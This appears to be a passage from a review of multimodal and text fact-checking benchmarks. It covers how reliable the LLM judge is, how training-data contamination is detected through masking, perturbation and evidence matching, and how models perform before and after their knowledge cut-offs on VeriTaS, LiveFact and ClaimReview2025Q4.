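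The judge's scores may also be unreliable. The organisers asked members of the five teams that submitted papers to rate how well samples of the systems' evidence covered the annotators' evidence. The correlation between two human raters was about 0.50, and between the raters and the judge it was 0.31 (1 means perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 means none). For evidence from HUMANE, the winning team, the correlation between the raters and the judge was only 0.06. HUMANE submitted text without images, which the raters often considered sufficient, while the annotators' evidence sometimes included the claim's picture. The judge may therefore have scored HUMANE too low. Overall, the human ratings put the systems in largely the same order as the judge did.

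Drchal's team found that the format of the evidence affects the score too. On the 152 validation claims, the team's system had an AVerImaTeC score of 0.31 when it submitted only its answers as evidence, and 0.39 when it joined each question to its answer. Much of the information was the same, so a gap of this size between two teams could come from presentation alone.

Even when a benchmark requires evidence, a system may not have used it. HUMANE and Drchal's team both had their model write the questions and answers in one step, with the retrieved pages in the prompt, so the organisers could not tell whether the answers came from those pages or from what the model already knew.

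## Events the model already knows, and benchmarks that add new claims

A model can judge a claim correctly because its training data included coverage of the event or the fact-check itself. Filtering the search results cannot prevent this contamination.

Fixed benchmarks become more contaminated with time. Their claims and verdicts come from public web pages, which developers also use to train new models, so a benchmark can get easier for newer models even if they are no better at checking claims. Xiao and colleagues made sure that every post in XFACTA was newer than GPT-4o's training data, which ended in October 2023. But GPT-5.2 has a knowledge cut-off of August 2025, four months after the last posts in the main collection, so its training data may cover every event in that collection.

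### Testing whether a model recalls the answer

One way to check for contamination is to remove the details that would let a model recognise a story. Lu and Setiawan did this with 2,554 text claims from AVeriTeC, most of them from 2020. They asked the language model Qwen3-14B whether each claim was true, without giving it any evidence, then replaced names, places and dates with placeholders and asked again.

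| | Original claims | Names removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| True claims recognised | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims recognised | 84.6% | 93.7% |

After masking, the model labeled more claims false, so it got more false claims right and fewer true ones, and its accuracy hardly changed. About 68% of the claims are false, so the model then did no better than always answering "false". Before masking, it labeled the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine true with full confidence, but it labeled the same claim false when placeholders were added.

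Masking also makes a claim harder to judge for a model that has not seen the events in training. To allow for this, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before almost all the claims. Masking raised the share of true claims it labelled correctly from 39.4% to 68.6%, and they concluded that most of Qwen's loss came from memory. But GPT-2-XL is a weak control, because it was only 60.6% accurate on the original claims and masking made it more likely to answer "true" whether or not a claim was true. Its results don't show how masking would affect a capable model that had not been trained on news from 2020. The safer conclusion is that Qwen's correct "true" answers depended heavily on names, and that its overall accuracy didn't reveal this.

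Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, changed the picture instead of the text, using general visual questions rather than news. In one example, an image generator replaced the speed-limit sign in a road photograph, changing the correct answer but leaving the rest of the scene much the same. To test the method, they deliberately trained open LVLMs on a benchmark's questions and answers.

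On the benchmark MMStar, a copy of Qwen2-VL-7B that had not been trained on the test set scored 62.0% on the original questions and 78.2% on altered versions, which were slightly easier. After three training passes over the answers, the model scored 99.0% on the originals and 56.0% on the altered versions. A lower score on the easier questions is a clear sign of memorisation, and a tester can detect it without a clean copy of the model. However, training directly on the test set probably leaves a much stronger trace than a fact-check that appears once among billions of web pages in the training data.

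The method is also hard to apply to fake news, because an altered news photograph is a fake under many labelling schemes. Changing the caption instead avoids this problem. VERITE and VeriTaS both contain true captions for pictures that had circulated with false ones. A model that remembers only that a picture was part of a hoax would wrongly label the picture with its true caption as fake.

### Testing on claims from after the cut-off

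A more common remedy is to test each model on claims published after its knowledge cut-off. Rothermel and colleagues update VeriTaS quarterly for this reason and have promised to continue until at least the end of 2028.

One test of the effect of the knowledge cut-off used 100 claims from each of the 25 quarters since the start of 2020. Eight models judged the claims without web search, and every model's error rose after its cut-off. The average mean squared error went from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8, not far below the error of about 1 that a model would get by always answering 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from around 0.3 to over 0.7.

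The table compares each model's error on this sample with its error on the full set of claims from the first quarter of 2026, which is after every model's cut-off.

| Model (no search) | Error, all quarters | Error, first quarter of 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.309 | 0.636 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.632 | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.363 | 0.453 | 0.090 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 | 0.701 | 0.181 |
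| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.525 | 0.675 | 0.150 |
| GPT-4o | 0.565 | 0.826 | 0.261 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.600 | 0.887 | 0.287 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.735 | 0.943 | 0.208 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest error on the sample from all quarters, but Claude Opus 4.6 is well ahead on the newest claims. A ranking based on the whole benchmark would therefore have put the wrong model first for checking recent news without search. The increases in error on the newest claims probably understate the effect of the training cut-off, because the sample from all quarters already includes some claims from after it. For GPT-4o, about ten of the 25 quarters fall after the cut-off.

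Most models still have higher error on the newest claims when they can search the web. Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.158 across all quarters and 0.275 on the newest one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.234 and 0.388. Part of this gap may come from search results that leak later information about the older claims. Claude's error was lower on the newest quarter, at 0.183 compared with 0.305 across all quarters, and the reason is unclear.

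The rise in error may have causes other than memory. The claims also changed over the years, with more videos and more AI-generated media. Rothermel and colleagues found the same pattern in text-only claims, so the growing share of videos can't explain it. But a steady increase in the difficulty of all kinds of claims would also make every model do worse after its cut-off than before it. The team also built the newest quarter differently, using newer Gemini models to rewrite claims and improved software to download media.

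Studies of other data disagree about the size of the effect. He et al. cite one that found no sudden drop after the cut-off and another that found a drop only for true claims. To separate memory from difficulty, researchers need to compare claims the model could have known about with claims from the same period that it could not.

### Keeping a benchmark up to date

A benchmark of recent claims needs a steady supply of new ones, which is hard to maintain if people have to collect them. Xiao and colleagues planned to find candidates for XFACTA with their own detector and have human reviewers check them. In a trial, they ran the detector on 500 posts from June and July 2025 by popular accounts that write about controversial topics. It labeled 265 posts fake and 235 real, and generated an explanation for each label to speed up the review.

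He and colleagues report that XFACTA was last updated in August 2025 and that nobody actively maintains it now. Further updates might have weakened the benchmark, because reviewers might have accepted some of the detector's mistakes. Other models that made the same mistakes would then have been scored as correct.

VeriTaS has an automatic pipeline, but its supply of fact-checks is shrinking: the number of ClaimReview records published each quarter has fallen since early 2025, after rising until then. Each quarter's claims also stop being a fair test once models are trained on later text. Claims from the first quarter of 2026 are a fair test for models whose training data ended in 2025, but a model trained on text up to the middle of 2026 would need claims from the second half of that year.

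Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built *LiveFact* from daily news instead of fact-checks. They are a different team from the one behind RW-Post. Their benchmark is text-only, and they plan to update it monthly. For November 2025, they collected 737 events from Google News and had the language model o4-mini write 4,392 claims about them, divided almost equally into real, fake and ambiguous. They reviewed each claim themselves in at least three rounds.

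Each event comes with three sets of search results, with cutoffs three days before the headline's date, on that date, and three days after it. Models are scored against the final truth, whatever the evidence, and separately against what a careful reader could conclude from the evidence available by the cutoff date. Under the second method, the label of the same claim can change with the cutoff.

| Evidence available up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
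|---|---|---|---|
| Three days before the headline | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The day of the headline | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| Three days after the headline | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

This design tests whether a model answers "ambiguous" when it is too early to decide, which the VeriTaS labels hardly test. Llama 3.3 70B was only 23.7% accurate on the earliest evidence because it kept answering "real" or "fake". The most accurate of the 18 models scored 82.8%, below the 84.2% it would have scored by always answering "ambiguous". GPT-5.2 had the highest macro-F1 at 64.2, compared with about 30 for always answering "ambiguous", so it did find some of the claims that a reader could already settle.

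Lu and Setiawan wrote that no dataset yet paired claims from after a model's training cut-off with dated evidence. LiveFact comes close, but its claims are machine-written. Its evidence consists only of page titles, sources and dates, because the team does not republish news articles.

Xu and colleagues also check for contamination by swapping names throughout the claims and evidence, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta". When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-30B on the benchmark's own answers, its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 99.9%, then fell to 84.8% on the version with swapped names. The drop revealed the memorisation, but the contaminated model still scored almost eight points above the clean model's original accuracy. A small drop after swapping names therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean.

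### Checking what a model knows about new claims

A claim's date only roughly indicates whether a model can already judge it. Gemini 3.1 Pro put 81.1% of the VeriTaS claims from early 2026 in the right category without search. Some of these answers must have come from general knowledge, how plausible the claims sounded, or a tendency to label claims false.

He and colleagues examined this using ClaimReview2025Q4, their benchmark of 901 claims from the last quarter of 2025. They built it because XFACTA was out of date and VeriTaS was not yet publicly available. They tested six models, including GPT-4o mini, whose training data ended two years before the claims, and GPT-5.2, whose training data ended about a month before them. The developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B have not published training cut-off dates.

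They defined a claim as contaminated for a model if the model already has knowledge that matches the evidence human fact-checkers used. Their test has three steps:

1. The model receives the claim and writes a fact-checking article from memory.
2. GPT-4o mini extracts the statements of evidence from this article and from the published fact-check.
3. A program measures how well the two lists match.

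The matching score is

s = (1/n) × the largest possible total similarity when each statement is paired at most once

where n is the number of statements from the human fact-check. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items to each other, finds the best set of pairs.

One of the claims was that Barron Trump, the US president's son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. Suppose the human article has three statements of evidence and the model's article has two, with these invented similarities:

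| Model's statement | Human: senators must be at least 30 | Human: he was born in March 2006 | Human: he has announced no campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 22 he would be too young for the Senate | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| The minimum age for a senator is 30 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both of the model's statements are most similar to the human statement about the age limit, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing the second statement with the age limit and the first with the date of birth gives the highest possible total, 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6. The score is 1.6 / 3 = 0.53. Without the third human statement it would be 1.6 / 2 = 0.80. Extra statements from the model never lower the score, so a long article has an advantage over a short one.

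He and colleagues measured similarity in three ways. METEOR mostly compares wording, and they used its usual threshold of 0.25. The other two measures use embedding models, which compare sentences by meaning, much as CLIP compares a caption with a picture. They set the threshold for these at 0.6, so a score of 0.53 would clear the toy claim but 0.80 would not. They flagged a claim for a model only if it reached the threshold on all three measures.

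He and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold to fit labels from two people with training in journalism or fact-checking, who marked 180 of the claims as contaminated or not and agreed on 97.8% of them. At this threshold, the two embedding measures matched the labels on 75.6% and 82.2% of the claims. Agreement may be a little lower on claims that weren't used to choose the threshold.

The test is also sensitive to small changes, because average scores on the new claims were between 0.53 and 0.60 on the embedding measures, just below or at the threshold. The averages on AVeriTeC were only slightly higher, between 0.62 and 0.67, although its claims are all from 2020 or earlier and the models had years of web text to learn about them. Two passages on the same subject probably score as fairly similar even when the model doesn't know the particular facts.

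### How flagged claims affect the scores

Between 17.1% and 29.3% of the new claims were flagged, depending on the model. The researchers then used each model to run DEFAME, a fact-checking system that chooses its own web and image searches. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted and not enough evidence.

| Model | Claims flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Accuracy, rest | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, rest |
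|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% | 57.7 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% | 57.5 | 47.2 |

Every model did worse on the claims that were not flagged. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop in macro-F1, at 11.3 points. The drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant.

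The effect on the overall benchmark score is much smaller, because most claims were not flagged. Gemini 3 Flash's overall accuracy works out to about 68.4%, 1.6 points above its accuracy on the unflagged claims. Across the six models, the difference ranges from one to about three points. This is enough to matter in a close comparison, but much smaller than the gap between old and new claims in VeriTaS.

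The ranking by macro-F1 also changed. Gemini 3 Flash was first on the flagged claims and fourth on the rest, while GPT-5.2 rose from third to first and DeepSeek from last to second. But the top three models on the unflagged claims are within 0.3 points of each other, so their order means little. Each model also had its own flagged set, so the models were not tested on identical claims.

To compare the models on the same items, He and colleagues kept only the claims that none of the three measures had flagged for any of the six models. This left only 154 of the 901 claims, of which 105 are labeled "refuted", 30 "not enough evidence" and 19 "supported".

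| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "refuted" (calculated) | 68.2% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 48.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62.3% | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.1% | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.2% | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.0% | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.4% | 39.1 |

No model was as accurate as a program that always answers "refuted", though all of them had a much higher macro-F1. The margin of error on accuracy is about eight points, so the table shows a reliable difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini, but not between most neighbouring models. Macro-F1 is even less certain, because a third of it depends on the 19 supported claims. DeepSeek's lead of about four points over GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance.

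These scores also don't estimate how the models would do on a typical day's news, because the filter keeps claims for which six models all failed to produce anything like the human evidence, and such claims are probably harder than average. Yet most of the scores are close to those on each model's own unflagged claims. GPT-5.2's macro-F1 fell only from 52.8 to 51.7, and DeepSeek's rose from 52.6 to 55.9. Only GPT-4o mini's fell much, by 7.7 points. Removing several hundred more claims therefore did not reveal much further inflation.

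### Contamination or sound reasoning

He and colleagues examined four claims that all six models had matched on all three measures. One says that Ronald Reagan signed a 1986 law requiring emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. Another concerns an English town that cancelled its New Year's fireworks in 2022 to protect a walrus. A third wrongly says that British residents over 60 can get a free television licence for life. People were sharing these claims in late 2025, but the facts needed to check them were years old.

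The fourth claim, about Barron Trump, was new, but the models could reject it by combining two old facts, his date of birth and the minimum age for senators. He and colleagues count this as contamination because they regard finding outside evidence as the central task of a fact-checking system, and a model that already has the evidence can skip that step.

There is a good case against using the word for such claims. A human fact-checker who knows the age limit for senators is not cheating by using it, and the published fact-check relied on it too. Knowing the limit might also help a model judge an unrelated claim next week. A fixed benchmark is misleading when the model instead remembers the verdict on a particular claim from 2020, because that memory won't help it judge unrelated ones.

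Whether to remove the flagged claims therefore depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If the aim is to predict accuracy on next month's claims, they should stay, because next month's claims will include some like them. If the aim is to test how well a system searches, they should be removed, or at least scored separately, because a correct verdict doesn't show whether the system found the answer by searching or already knew it.

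Reasoning from old facts can also give the right verdict for an insufficient reason. The age limit proves that Barron Trump could not serve as a senator after the 2028 election, but the claim was that he had announced a run, and people can announce campaigns for offices they aren't eligible to hold. To refute the claim, a model would need recent evidence about whether he had made such an announcement.

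The flagged claims may also be easier to check. Many clear web pages cover a claim about a famous law from 1986, so even a system with no memory of the law would find the answer quickly. He and colleagues tried to rule out other differences by comparing the claims' embeddings. The average similarity was 88.2% among flagged claims, 89.9% among the rest and 87.9% between the two groups. These figures suggest that the groups have similar topics and wording, but they give little indication of how hard the claims are to check.

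They also counted how often a system switched to a different aspect of the claim between searches. Qwen switched 0.89 times per flagged claim and 1.24 times per unflagged one, and Gemini 3 Pro switched 1.22 and 1.54 times. They suggest that prior knowledge lets a model go straight to the right evidence, but an easy claim would produce the same pattern because the first search would be enough.

The models' training cut-off dates give some support to the explanation that the claims are easier. GPT-4o mini's training data ended almost two years before GPT-5.2's, so if the flags mainly reflected memories of recent events, GPT-5.2 should have had more of them. It had fewer (17.1% against 23.0%). The test seems to detect mostly long-established facts, along with differences in how the models write their articles.

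Comparing models on claims that were flagged for only one of them would help settle the question. If claims flagged for Qwen but not for GPT-5.2 are simply easy, both models should do better on them than on claims flagged for neither. If Qwen's memory is what helps, only Qwen should do better. He and colleagues already have the flags and verdicts needed for this comparison, although the groups might be small.
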